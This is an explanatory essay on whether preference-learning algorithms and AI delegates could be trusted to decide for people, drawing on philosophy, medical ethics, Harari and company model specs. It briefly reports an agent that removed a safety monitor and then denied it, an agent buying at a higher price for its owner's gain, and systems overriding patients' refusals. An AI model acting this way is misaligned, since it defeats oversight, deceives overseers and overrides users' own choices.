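# Could an Algorithm That Knows Your Preferences Be Trusted to Decide What Is Best for You?

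## What it means for an algorithm to know a person and decide for them

Algorithms already make many small decisions for people, such as which song plays next or which road to take home. Many AI assistants can now also book, buy and reply in a person's name. They run on large language models, programs that learn to write text from very large amounts of existing text. Some writers, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, expect people to hand over large decisions too. They think an algorithm with enough data about a person will know that person's wishes better than the person does, and could then choose their career or spouse, cast their vote or even govern on their behalf. An *AI delegate* is a system that acts or votes in a person's name, using what it has learned about them.

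The argument goes from "it knows me" to "it may decide for me" in one step, but both phrases are ambiguous. Knowing a person can mean predicting what they will choose, the way a waiter knows what a regular customer will order, or knowing what is good for them, the way an old friend knows that the customer's new job will make her miserable. Someone could have either kind of knowledge without the other. Deciding for a person can mean anything from making a suggestion to leaving them no say.

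### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as the train above the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective and comparative evaluation. Liking trains is not enough to count as a preference, because it involves no comparison. Because a preference is subjective, a person can prefer the train without claiming that it is better in some impersonal sense.

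Suppose Ines tells her friends she would rather cycle to work than drive. That is her *stated* preference. But she drives four days out of five, so her *revealed* preference, the one an observer would infer from what she does, is for the car. A new railway line would get her to work sooner and let her read on the way, but she has not heard of it. Her *informed* preference, the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly, is for the train. An algorithm designed to give Ines what she prefers could choose the bicycle, the car or the train, depending on which kind of preference it followed.

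What people say they prefer shifts with the wording of the question, and they do not always answer honestly, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out. They also leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, because the traveller did not think to rule that out.

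In their experiment, 267 US adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose such lotteries for them. One agent saw only the choices, another saw only the instructions, and both had to predict what the same person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices got 74% right and the agent with the instructions got 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. The gap closed when an AI system wrote the instructions instead, so the preferences could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. The three-point gap is small, and lotteries with known odds are an unusually clean case. A more telling sign of limited self-knowledge is that when participants picked which of the two agents should act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

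What people say they value is still some guide to what they prefer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who cared about a quality favoured models that other people perceived as strong on it. But they did not favour answers that scored higher on *stand-in measures* of the quality, which are measurable features of the text used in place of something hard to measure. Their stated priorities were therefore roughly accurate, but gave little help to anyone who wanted to turn them into a number.

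Inferring preferences from behaviour avoids the problems of relying on what people say, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. One reason is that choices depend on what people believe as well as what they want. Ines, for example, drives partly because she doesn't know of any train. Behaviour is also poor evidence of people's preferences in situations they rarely face. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives the example of emergencies, where a mistake could matter a great deal.

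Informed preferences seem like the better target because they correct for ignorance and confused thinking. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, they are what a person would want after thorough deliberation with full information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". Hardly anyone has ever been in that condition, so there is no record of what people prefer in it. Anyone who wants to know Ines's informed preferences has to start from her actual ones and make corrections that the data doesn't contain.

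So a company that promises a system "aligned with user preferences" could mean several things. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) criticizes this ambiguity and adds another possible meaning, "deep" preferences, which are those that would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments.

### Three things "know" can mean

In the least demanding sense, an algorithm knows a person if it can predict what they will do. A program with a year of Ines's location data can guess every morning that she will take the car and be right four times in five, without modeling why she drives. A more ambitious version is a *digital twin*, a model built from data about one person that predicts what they would say or choose. A practical advantage of prediction is that anyone can check it against what the person then does.

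Knowing what Ines would choose on reflection is harder, and better prediction alone is not enough. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot learn from behaviour both what people prefer and how rational they are without first making assumptions about how people ought to reason. Ines may prefer the car and act sensibly, prefer the bicycle but give in to laziness each morning, or, absurdly, detest the car and steadily act against her own wishes. All three explanations predict tomorrow's drive equally well, so observing another year of drives cannot show which is right. If she puts her helmet by the door at night, that is evidence that she prefers the bicycle only if the observer already assumes that her evening plans reflect her preferences better than her morning actions do.

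Then there is knowing what would be good for her. The option that is *best for a person* is the one under which that person's own life goes better than under any other. This can differ even from an informed preference, and Ines need not be making a mistake when it does. She might prefer the train for the sake of the climate, knowing that cycling would do more for her heart. The economist Amartya Sen made the general point in 1977: people's choices express concern for others, views about justice and loyalty to traditions, as well as concern for themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, one cannot then tie preference tightly both to choice and to welfare. (What is best for Ines is a separate matter, too, from what passes a safety or health standard, and from what she owes other people. Gabriel observes that stealing may be in someone's interest.)

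An experiment by Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, shows how far apart predicting and judging can come. They borrowed an old distinction from political theory. A representative may vote as the constituents would, which is what these researchers mean by "delegate", a narrower sense than "AI delegate" has here. Or the representative may act as a trustee and vote according to a judgement of what serves the constituents. The researchers had a language model write biographies of a hundred fictional Americans. Models then predicted each one's vote on a list of policies and, separately, judged which vote would serve that person. In one version of the judging task the model gave "yes" and "no" each a score from 0 to 100 for how well the person would fare in each of six successive five-year periods, and the program added up the scores for each answer:

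U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. With α near 1, years 25 to 30 count almost as much as the first five. The vote went to whichever answer had the higher total.

When models predicted how fictional voters would vote on a proposal to increase immigration to the United States, 59% of the predicted votes were in favour. When the models judged what would serve the same people over the long term, support rose to 92%. On restricting carbon emissions, it rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The two shifts should be treated differently because experts broadly agree on the need to cut emissions, which gives an outside standard for the models' judgement. There is no such agreement on immigration, and there the votes moved towards the position the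 models took by default, when they were given no voter to consider. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's predictions matched its own default for 57% of the fictional voters, and its judgements of their long-term interest matched it for 72%. The exact figures matter little, since the voters were invented and the models are now old. But a model's own leanings have room to influence its judgement of what is good for Ines, because that judgement can't be checked against her the way a prediction of her vote can.

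Developers still ask current systems to do more than predict. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced changes to the company's public description of how its models should behave. Models should go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions and values. To do this, they should draw on past conversations and stored memories, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *Claude's Constitution*, a comparable document for Anthropic's models, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and should reflect care for people's deep interests. Neither company concludes that the model should decide for people. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and Anthropic wants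 Claude to treat users as adults who can determine what is good for them.

### Advising, acting and deciding

An algorithm may only *advise*. Ines's phone suggests the train, and she decides whether to take it. The medical school of the National University of Singapore is building a more serious example, which NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes as a "patient co-pilot". It presents a patient with a series of scenarios to learn how much longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others matter to them, and how those priorities shift. It is meant to help people connect what they care about with complicated medical information.

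An algorithm may also *act unless the person objects*. Ines's phone buys a season ticket on Sunday night unless she cancels first. How much control this leaves her depends on whether she notices, how long she has to object, and whether anyone can undo the purchase. For the traveller with the non-refundable ticket, objecting after the agent has paid is too late.

Or the algorithm may *decide with no appeal*. Suppose Ines's employer adopts a system that assigns each worker a means of travel, and no one can change the assignment. This can also happen without anyone planning it, as when a system acts unless the person objects and the person is unconscious.

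Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw finer distinctions based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They imagine an agent with the same model, tools and task (a report on the economic effects of generative AI) in each case, and change only how it involves the user. An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant can comment and ask for changes but may be unable to take control directly. Since the agent is equally capable throughout, its designers choose its autonomy, meaning the extent to which they let it run without the user.

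However well a system knows Ines, it could still be limited to advising her. The argument that an algorithm should decide for a person because it knows them better therefore needs a further premise, for instance that Ines would ignore good advice or would rather not be bothered. Conversely, a system that knows her badly may hold a great deal of power over her simply because someone built it that way.

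### What trust would require

Trusting an algorithm to decide takes more than believing it is skilled. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes *competence trust*, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its job, from *alignment trust*, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. A third condition concerns what happens when either belief is wrong.

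The system must first be accurate at the specific task it is given. A good record of predicting purchases is little evidence that the purchases benefited the buyer. Errors can also be mundane. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

The algorithm must also aim at the person's good, not its owner's. Riedl and Desai call the danger that it will favor its owner the *agentic loyalty problem*. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user paid less than the limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. An agent's inaccuracy tends to become apparent eventually, but its disloyalty may not, because customers can be satisfied with the result.

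Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, traces the difficulty to the developer, who stands between user and assistant and controls the assistant's behaviour, memory and persona. Users cannot see how the developer trains or tests the assistant, so they cannot independently check whose interest it serves. Lange's remedy comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in the interest of someone who depends on them. Companies design assistants to appear attentive and concerned, and they invite users to rely on that. Lange argues that a developer who does this has in effect undertaken to act for the user, and owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour whatever the terms of service say. This is an argument about what the duty ought to be, since fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes. If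 it did, an agent with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, remove it or decline the job.

Finally, someone must be able to correct the system and answer for it. A human agent with authority to spend $100 who spends $150 may have to pay the other $50, and that prospect keeps human agents careful. Software can neither pay nor be deterred by the prospect of paying, so a person or a company has to be liable, and accountability gets harder to trace as systems act more on their own. It also matters who can make corrections. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine human oversight, because imperfect training may have left a model with harmful values or mistaken views, but they add that this does not mean doing whatever individual users say. A company's power to correct its model protects Ines only to the extent that the company notices her problem and cares about it. If an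 AI delegate acts in her name, she would need some power to correct it herself.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. An algorithm that is accurate but not loyal may even be worse than one that is neither, since a seller who knows exactly what Ines will fall for can do her more harm than one who has to guess.

### The positions

Supporters of letting the algorithm choose argue that whoever knows a person's wishes best will choose best for that person, and that a machine will soon know them best. Others would also let it vote or govern. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* says that elections give representatives only coarse information about what citizens want, and proposes AI as the remedy. Critics such as Gabriel reply that preferences are not enough, because people sometimes want what harms them, and people who have had little may learn to want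 little. Another objection is that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, so no calculation could settle a choice between, say, a friendship and a salary. And some hold that people should decide for themselves even where the algorithm would decide better, because a life chosen by someone else is in an important respect not one's own.

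## The difference between what is best for a person and what is right by a standard

An option is *right by a standard* when it meets a stated test, such as a safety limit or a medical guideline. Whether a car stops within the required distance, for example, doesn't depend on who owns it. Several options may pass the same test, or none may. Finding what is best for a person means ranking the options, and the ranking depends heavily on what that person values. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about their options, and a different option can still be best for each of them.

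Much of the reputation of algorithms comes from tasks where their answers can be checked. A doctor can use a biopsy result to check whether a program was right about a tumour without knowing what the patient hopes to do with her life, but there is no comparable test for whether a career or a marriage is best for her.

### Three treatments and one rule

Suppose Ines, the commuter who says she would rather cycle, falls seriously ill. Her hospital knows of three treatments, and the table gives invented figures for each.

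| Treatment | Alive after five years | Serious complications | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 92% | 4% | 6 months |
| Radiotherapy | 84% | 2% | 2 months |
| Tablets | 76% | 1% | none |

The hospital offers only treatments that keep at least 80% of patients alive for five years and cause serious complications in fewer than 5%. Surgery and radiotherapy meet this standard, but the tablets don't, because too few patients survive. A clerk could work this out without meeting Ines, and the result would be the same for every patient with her illness.

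The rule doesn't rank surgery above radiotherapy or the other way round, and better survival data would not change that. To get a ranking, someone has to find out what matters to Ines. She dreads a long recovery. For every month of it she avoided, she would accept a chance of survival three percentage points lower. One crude way to score the treatments for her is

score = S − w × M

Here S is the percentage of patients alive after five years, M is the recovery time in months, and w is the number of percentage points the patient would give up to avoid one month of recovery. With w = 3, surgery scores 92 − 18 = 74, radiotherapy scores 84 − 6 = 78, and the tablets score 76, so radiotherapy is best for Ines.

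Her neighbour Omar has the same illness. He has small children and minds the recovery much less, so his w is 1 and surgery scores highest, with 86 against 82 for radiotherapy. Greta is 83 and does not want to spend half a year recovering. Her w is 5, so the tablets score highest even though they fail the hospital's rule, with 76 against 74 for radiotherapy and 62 for surgery.

On these figures surgery is best for anyone whose w is below 2, radiotherapy for anyone between 2 and 4, and the tablets for anyone above 4. The hospital can learn S and M from thousands of other patients, but w has to come from the person in the bed, who may never have put a number on it. An algorithm with excellent survival data could apply the rule perfectly and still be no help to Ines in choosing between the two treatments that pass. (The formula also assumes that survival and recovery trade against each other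 at a fixed rate, which anyone who believes in incommensurable values would question.)

If Ines is competent, meaning roughly that she can understand the choice and reason about it, she may also refuse both. But the formula ranks the tablets above doing nothing at every value of w, as long as untreated patients survive less often than patients on the tablets, which need no recovery. So a patient who refuses everything either cares about something the formula leaves out, such as her religion, or is mistaken about what is best for her. She has the right to refuse in both cases.

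### A court in search of the one best option

English judges have taken much the same two steps, first applying a standard and then ranking the options that meet it. In *Re S*, the Court of Appeal considered whether to sterilise a woman who could not make the decision herself. Dame Elisabeth Butler-Sloss held that the proposed treatments must first fall within the range of opinion acceptable among competent and responsible doctors. Several treatments might meet that standard, and each would be lawful. But "there could only logically be one best option", and the judges had to identify it by asking what was in the patient's best interests.

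Holm and Edgar (2008), in *Best Interest*, reply that logic guarantees nothing of the kind. They begin with the theory most favourable to the judge, on which a rational person chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. They compare two options:

0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 20

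0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.05 × 360 = 20

The first is fairly safe and the second is a long shot, but they tie, so there are two best options. This isn't much of a problem for a judge, because exact ties must be rare and either option will do when one occurs.

In a more awkward example, they change the long shot to an 85% chance of 0, a 5% chance of −100 and a 10% chance of 360. Its expected utility rises to 31, so under the theory, a rational person must now take it. A cautious person might still prefer the safe option, which never turns out worse than 10. Holm and Edgar think it is an open question whether such caution is irrational. If it isn't, two patients could agree on the probability and value of every outcome and still differ about what to do. Anyone choosing for Ines would need to know how she feels about risk as well as what she wants.

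A court deciding what is best for someone may also use its own values instead of that person's. In a 2005 case about withdrawing treatment from a man with strong Muslim beliefs, the trial judge first considered whether he had any chance of recovering a quality of life that would justify his discomfort, and turned to his family's religious beliefs only at the end. On appeal, Lord Justice Waller defended this sequence, saying that the beliefs could hardly change the result once the judge had found that more treatment would bring suffering without benefit. Holm and Edgar object that the court applied its own values first and called them "the key question". It had tested the treatment against a standard, a tolerable quality of life, and presented the result as what was best for this man. They add that such a default favours parties such as hospital trusts, whose values already resemble the court's.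 Similarly, when language models judged which vote on immigration would serve fictional Americans, their judgements moved towards the models' own default position.

Even if there is always one best option, people may not be able to find it. Many scientific questions have one answer but no known method for finding it. The existence of a best option also wouldn't mean that a court should decide, and Holm and Edgar would often leave the decision to the people it affects most. They can see why judges find the idea of a single best option attractive. In a case about conjoined twins, Lord Justice Ward wrote that judges end up convinced that "there is only one right answer and that the court has given it". That conviction must comfort judges when a life depends on their ruling. Software that always puts a single recommendation at the top of the screen could give its users the same poorly justified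 comfort.

Holm and Edgar also offer a more modest reading of what courts do. When doctors reasonably disagree about treatment, someone has to decide, so the judge picks a reasonable option, knowing it may turn out to be wrong. This is a sensible account of how to decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves, but it does not support overruling a patient who is able to choose.

### A machine and a patient who refuses

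Engineers and ethicists in Munich faced the problem of refusal when they built METHAD, a program that advises on ethical dilemmas in hospitals. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe it as a proof of concept in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. The only earlier attempt they know of, by Anderson, Anderson and Armen in 2006, dealt only with whether staff should accept or challenge a competent patient's refusal of a treatment that would help. METHAD handles many kinds of case, using three of the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medical ethics in 1979: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The team left out the fourth, justice, because countries disagree too much about how to share out health care.

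Staff, or staff and patient together, enter twenty facts about the case, including how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely that is, what could go wrong, and how competent the patient is. A slider records whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one, which is METHAD's nearest equivalent to w. The answers feed into a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of 21 nodes with 54 weighted connections and labels most people would recognise, such as "autonomy". Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections, adds them up, and passes on the result. This repeats until the values stop changing. The output is a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

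The team set the weights using 69 cases, mostly from textbooks, each with a solution. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists supplied the one a hospital ethics committee would most likely reach. A learning procedure started with random sets of weights, kept those whose results came closest to the solutions, and combined and altered them over many generations.

METHAD did well on most types of case. But when competent patients refused a treatment with large benefits, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they decline a blood transfusion, its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the solution, meaning it favored treating them against their will too strongly. Meier and colleagues trace the error to the training cases. Many of these paired a long gain in life and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the program had not learned that a patient's refusal can override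 those benefits. They added variations in which autonomy determines the recommendation. In a later example, the output first rises sharply in response to the medical benefits, then falls to a recommendation not to treat.

Meier and colleagues report that METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it had not seen. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, and they measure only agreement with ethicists. A program that scored 100% would have learned which decisions a committee approves. The committee's approval is also a standard, although a humane one that leaves room for what the patient wants.

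The repair left refusal as one weight among others, so a large enough medical benefit could in principle still outweigh it. In law, a competent adult's refusal settles the matter, and a programmer could have written that in as a fixed rule. The team chose weights because clinical ethics involves many partly competent patients and interacting considerations, which a long list of rigid rules handles badly. Weights seem right for most of their cases, but a fixed rule is better when a competent adult refuses.

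When a patient is not competent, METHAD should look for other evidence of her wishes, first in any written instructions and then from someone who can speak for her. It should go by medical benefit and harm alone only if her wishes are entirely unknown. In that case, most legal systems follow the *best-interest* approach and choose the treatment with the best clinical outcome by generally shared standards. Despite its name, this approach relies on a standard, because nobody knows what the patient valued.

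### Which decisions to hand over

This might help separate the decisions an algorithm may make from those it may not. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, tries three ways of separating them and rejects two.

Kozlovski argues that some high-stakes decisions can properly go to a machine, since people already let software trade stocks, help decide who gets a loan and drive cars. This counts against the obvious way of dividing decisions, which is by stakes, with the machine picking the toothpaste and lunch and the person deciding about marriage and where to live. The argument is a little hasty, because people may be unwise to let software do these things, but the treatment example supports its conclusion. Checking a complication rate against a limit can be a matter of life and death, and a machine may well do it better than a tired doctor.

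Kozlovski rejects the proposal that people should keep personal decisions and hand over impersonal ones to an algorithm. If there were a correct answer to which job is ideal for someone, he argues, it would be absurd to ignore it merely because the question is personal. And some impersonal questions may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce medical resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. His point about the ideal job assumes that deciding is valuable only as a way to get the right answer. People who think it matters that they choose their own job would reject that assumption.

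Kozlovski concludes that the difference lies in the structure of the choice. Stocks can be ranked by return on a single scale. Careers may not be so easy to rank, because being a musician is better for artistic pleasure and being an accountant is better for financial security. Neither may be better overall, and yet they may not be equally good, a relation the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity. Such a choice has no correct answer, even though an algorithm could easily produce an answer. Kozlovski thinks the person has to decide by committing to one kind of life.

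Kozlovski's distinction is close to the one between what is right by a standard and what is best for a person, but it is not the same. Given what Ines cares about, radiotherapy is best for her, and an algorithm that knew her well enough could work that out. Kozlovski allows for such clear cases. For example, an accounting job that takes only ten hours a week might be better than the music. So some questions about what is best for a person have answers, but it is uncertain how many do. Kozlovski believes that hard choices fill human life, but he argues from examples, and nobody has counted. His distinction does show a gap in Harari's move from cars to marriages, because drivers broadly agree that fewer crashes are better, but there is no similar measure for comparing two possible marriages.

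### Who set the 80%?

Whether a treatment meets the hospital's rule is a factual question, but someone had to make value judgements to choose the rule's numbers. If the minimum for survival were 75%, the tablets would pass and Greta could have them. If it were 90%, radiotherapy would fail and Ines would lose the treatment that is best for her. Someone also chose to measure survival over five years rather than ten, drew the line between serious and minor complications, and left out recovery time. Data can show how many patients die after each treatment, but whoever wrote the rule had to decide, for everyone, how many deaths are acceptable.

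Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how this happens when schools, welfare agencies or employers adopt AI systems. Such a system may use a predicted cost to represent how much help someone needs, a score to represent merit, and an eligibility threshold to represent opportunity. People select these measures before the system has considered any particular person, so the measures have already shaped the options that person is offered. Greta might carefully compare surgery and radiotherapy and never learn that the tablets existed. Ji offers an argument and some cases but does not measure how often this occurs. It can happen without bad intentions, and Ji expects it to do the most harm to people who are least able to recover from a bad decision.

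A second difficulty for the distinction is that standards can rank options as well as sort them. An engineer can rank cars by deaths per billion kilometres, and the hospital could rank its treatments by safety alone. The hospital would first have to decide what safety meant, because surgery has the best survival rate but the most complications, while the tablets have the worst survival rate but the fewest complications. Once it had decided, it could rank every treatment from first to last without considering Ines.

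So the contrast between passing a test and coming first in a ranking is only a rough guide. The deeper difference is whose values are used. A standard applies one set of values, chosen by the people who wrote it, to everybody, while what is best for Ines depends on her own values. For a patient who cared only about survival, an algorithm that ranked treatments by survival would also pick what was best for her.

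There are still good reasons to have standards. A hospital can't realistically negotiate with each patient how much risk its surgeons may take. People can also challenge a published rule, as Greta might if she learned why the hospital would not give her the tablets. She would find it harder to challenge a threshold that a system had set itself and never disclosed.

### What people owe one another

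In ethics, "right" has another meaning. An act is *morally right* if what people owe one another permits or requires it. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished the right from the good. He applied "right" to acts and "good" to things like knowledge, pleasure and motives, and he denied that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thought most people would say the promise should still be kept, and he agreed.

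He held that people have several basic duties, including to keep promises, to make up for harm they have done and not to injure others. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Beauchamp and Childress's principles, which are built into METHAD, work the same way.

An option can pass a standard, be best for the person and still be morally wrong. Suppose Ines refuses radiotherapy because of an unfounded fear, and a doctor sedates her and gives it to her anyway. The treatment meets the hospital's rule and may well be best for her, but the doctor has still wronged her. Or suppose the hospital has one place left for surgery this month and has promised it to another patient. Taking the place would be best for Omar, and an AI delegate that acted only in his interests might get the booking system to give it to him. No amount of information about Omar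 would show that he was entitled to the place.

Utilitarians disagree with Ross and hold that the right act is the one with the best overall result. But as Holm and Edgar point out, "best" then means best for everyone the decision affects. A utilitarian, too, would have to consider the other patient before giving the place to Omar.

### Firm limits and personal values in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec combines standards with an attempt to serve what each person values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Like the hospital's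 rule, the firm limits apply to everyone. Within them, the model is supposed to find out what each user cares about.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences that a model infers from past conversations must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. If Ines's assistant had inferred from old chats that she dreads long recoveries, and she now asked it to book the surgery, it would have no authority to book radiotherapy instead. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the document's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.

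Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this risks *paternalism*, which is overriding people's choices for their own good. Someone about to send an angry email may well regret it later. The model can point that out and help the person think again, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So even an accurate estimate of a person's informed preference gives the model a reason to speak up but does not permit it to decide for them.

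But an angry email is an easy case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases. It is harder to say how strongly a model should press someone who is about to refuse surgery, or how often to raise the subject again.

The firm limits contain value judgements, just as the 80% does. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's (2025) aims included preventing serious harm to users and others, and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. These aims will often lead to the same limit, but they could conflict, for instance over a frank answer that would help the user and embarrass OpenAI. Mowshowitz found that the strictest prohibitions, which the document calls red lines, were unchanged in the new version.

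Writing down a limit also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document, and Constantin notes that the company disclosed, a week before publishing it, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

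## The case for letting an algorithm choose for a person

Harari made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Homo Deus* and has repeated it in many talks and interviews. In his account, people in the Middle Ages who faced a hard decision asked a priest what God wanted. Over the last few centuries, they learned to consult their own feelings instead, an outlook he calls *humanism*. In a February 2017 talk, published in The Singju Post's *Homo Deus*, he imagines a carmaker that gives Nobel laureates, psychologists and artists four years to design the perfect car. If customers don't buy it, humanists conclude that the experts were wrong, because customers are the highest authority on what they want.

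Harari thinks authority is now moving again, from people's feelings to data. He calls this outlook *dataism*. Applied to one person's choices, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have authority over their own choices only because each person knows best what he or she wants and feels.
2. An algorithm with enough data about a person will know this better than the person does.
3. Whoever knows better what a person wants and feels will choose better for that person.
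4. So authority over the person's choices should pass to the algorithm.

Harari himself predicts that authority *will* pass to algorithms, and one can believe that prediction and still deplore it. The conclusion that authority *should* pass to them depends on the word "only" in premise 1. If people had some other claim to run their own lives, an algorithm could know them better than they know themselves, choose better for them and still have no right to decide.

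### How an algorithm might come to know better

Harari spends most of his effort on premise 2. An algorithm is a set of steps for solving a problem, and he thinks feelings are algorithms too. Suppose a baboon sees bananas on a tree near a lion. It has to weigh the risk of starving against the risk that the lion will catch it. These risks depend on how hungry the baboon is, how ripe the bananas are and how fast the lion looks. The baboon can't do sums, but its nervous system makes the calculation in a split second, and the baboon feels the answer as courage or fear.

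In *Homo Deus*, Harari argues that a human being is a collection of algorithms, with no single self in charge and no free will. He concludes that an outside algorithm that monitored the whole body could know "exactly who I am, how I feel and what I want" (quoted in Open Source Ecology's notes on the book).

Until recently nobody had the means. The KGB could follow someone everywhere and record every conversation without learning what went on in that person's head. Harari, in *A Future Without Free Will*, puts what has changed into a formula:

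B × C × D = AHH

In Harari's formula, B × C × D = AHH, B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and AHH is the "ability to hack humans", which means understanding and manipulating them from outside. The formula can't be used to calculate anything, but the multiplication shows that the ability is zero if any of the three is missing. The KGB had plenty of data but very little biological knowledge or computing power. Harari also expects the data to become far more intimate. An e-reader can already record which pages someone reads quickly and where they stop reading. With sensors on the reader's body, it could also record how each sentence affects their blood pressure.

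An algorithm might also come to choose better than people do because their own judgment gets worse. Harari expects governments and companies to become so good at manipulating feelings that people can no longer rely on what they feel. People would then be like a pilot with vertigo, who must ignore his own senses and trust the instruments. But the maker of the instruments did not cause the pilot's vertigo, and people would have less reason to trust an algorithm from a company that had made their feelings unreliable.

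Harari's best real example is the actress Angelina Jolie, who felt perfectly healthy when a genetic test found a mutation that, by his account, gives women an 87% chance of breast cancer. She had both breasts removed. Harari expects people to trust data over their feelings outside medicine too. But the test corrected Jolie's belief about her body, not her understanding of what she wanted, which was presumably to stay alive. Another woman with the same result might choose frequent scans instead because she dreads surgery more.

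He then imagines that his boyfriend wants them either to marry or to separate, and that he asks Google what to do. Google has read his emails, listened to his calls and tracked his heart rate on every date, and it has data on millions of other relationships. It recommends marriage "with a probability of 87%". It also predicts that he will dislike the advice because he thinks he could find someone better-looking. His instincts, which evolved on the African savanna, give looks a weight of 30%, but their true effect on a relationship's long-term success is 11%.

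Harari made these numbers up to illustrate the idea, but there are two difficulties with the comparison. Researchers can count how many women with a mutation develop cancer, but before they can count successful marriages, they have to decide what success is. A couple who stay together for forty years because neither can afford to leave would meet some definitions and not others. The two weights may also measure different things. The 11% is an estimate of how much looks help relationships last. If the 30% is a bad guess at the same quantity, Google has corrected a mistake. But the 30% may be how much he cares about looks, just as w in the treatment example was how much Ines cared about avoiding a long recovery, and then no statistics about other couples could show that it was wrong.

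### Better on average

In another talk, Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), Harari says the algorithm only has to be "better than the average human", not perfect. He thinks this is not very hard, because people make terrible mistakes in the most important decisions of their lives and realise it ten years later. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) gives the example of students, who choose a degree under pressure from parents, friends and professors, with ideas from films, and without really knowing what a profession demands or what they are good at.

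It would be unfair to reject an algorithm for making some mistakes when the students would make more. But an average can hide differences between students. Suppose 100 students choose a degree and, ten years later, rate how well it turned out from 0 to 10. Eighty have common tastes, and the algorithm has data on thousands of people like them. The other twenty want something unusual.

| Who chooses | The 80 | The 20 | Average |
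|---|---|---|---|
| Every student | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| The algorithm, for everyone | 7 | 3 | 6.2 |
| The algorithm for the 80, the students for the 20 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |

The algorithm scores 6.2 and the students score 6.0, so the algorithm passes Harari's test. But the unusual students end up with half the rating they would have had by choosing for themselves. Every student does at least as well under the last arrangement as under any other, and that arrangement is possible only if students may refuse the algorithm's choice.

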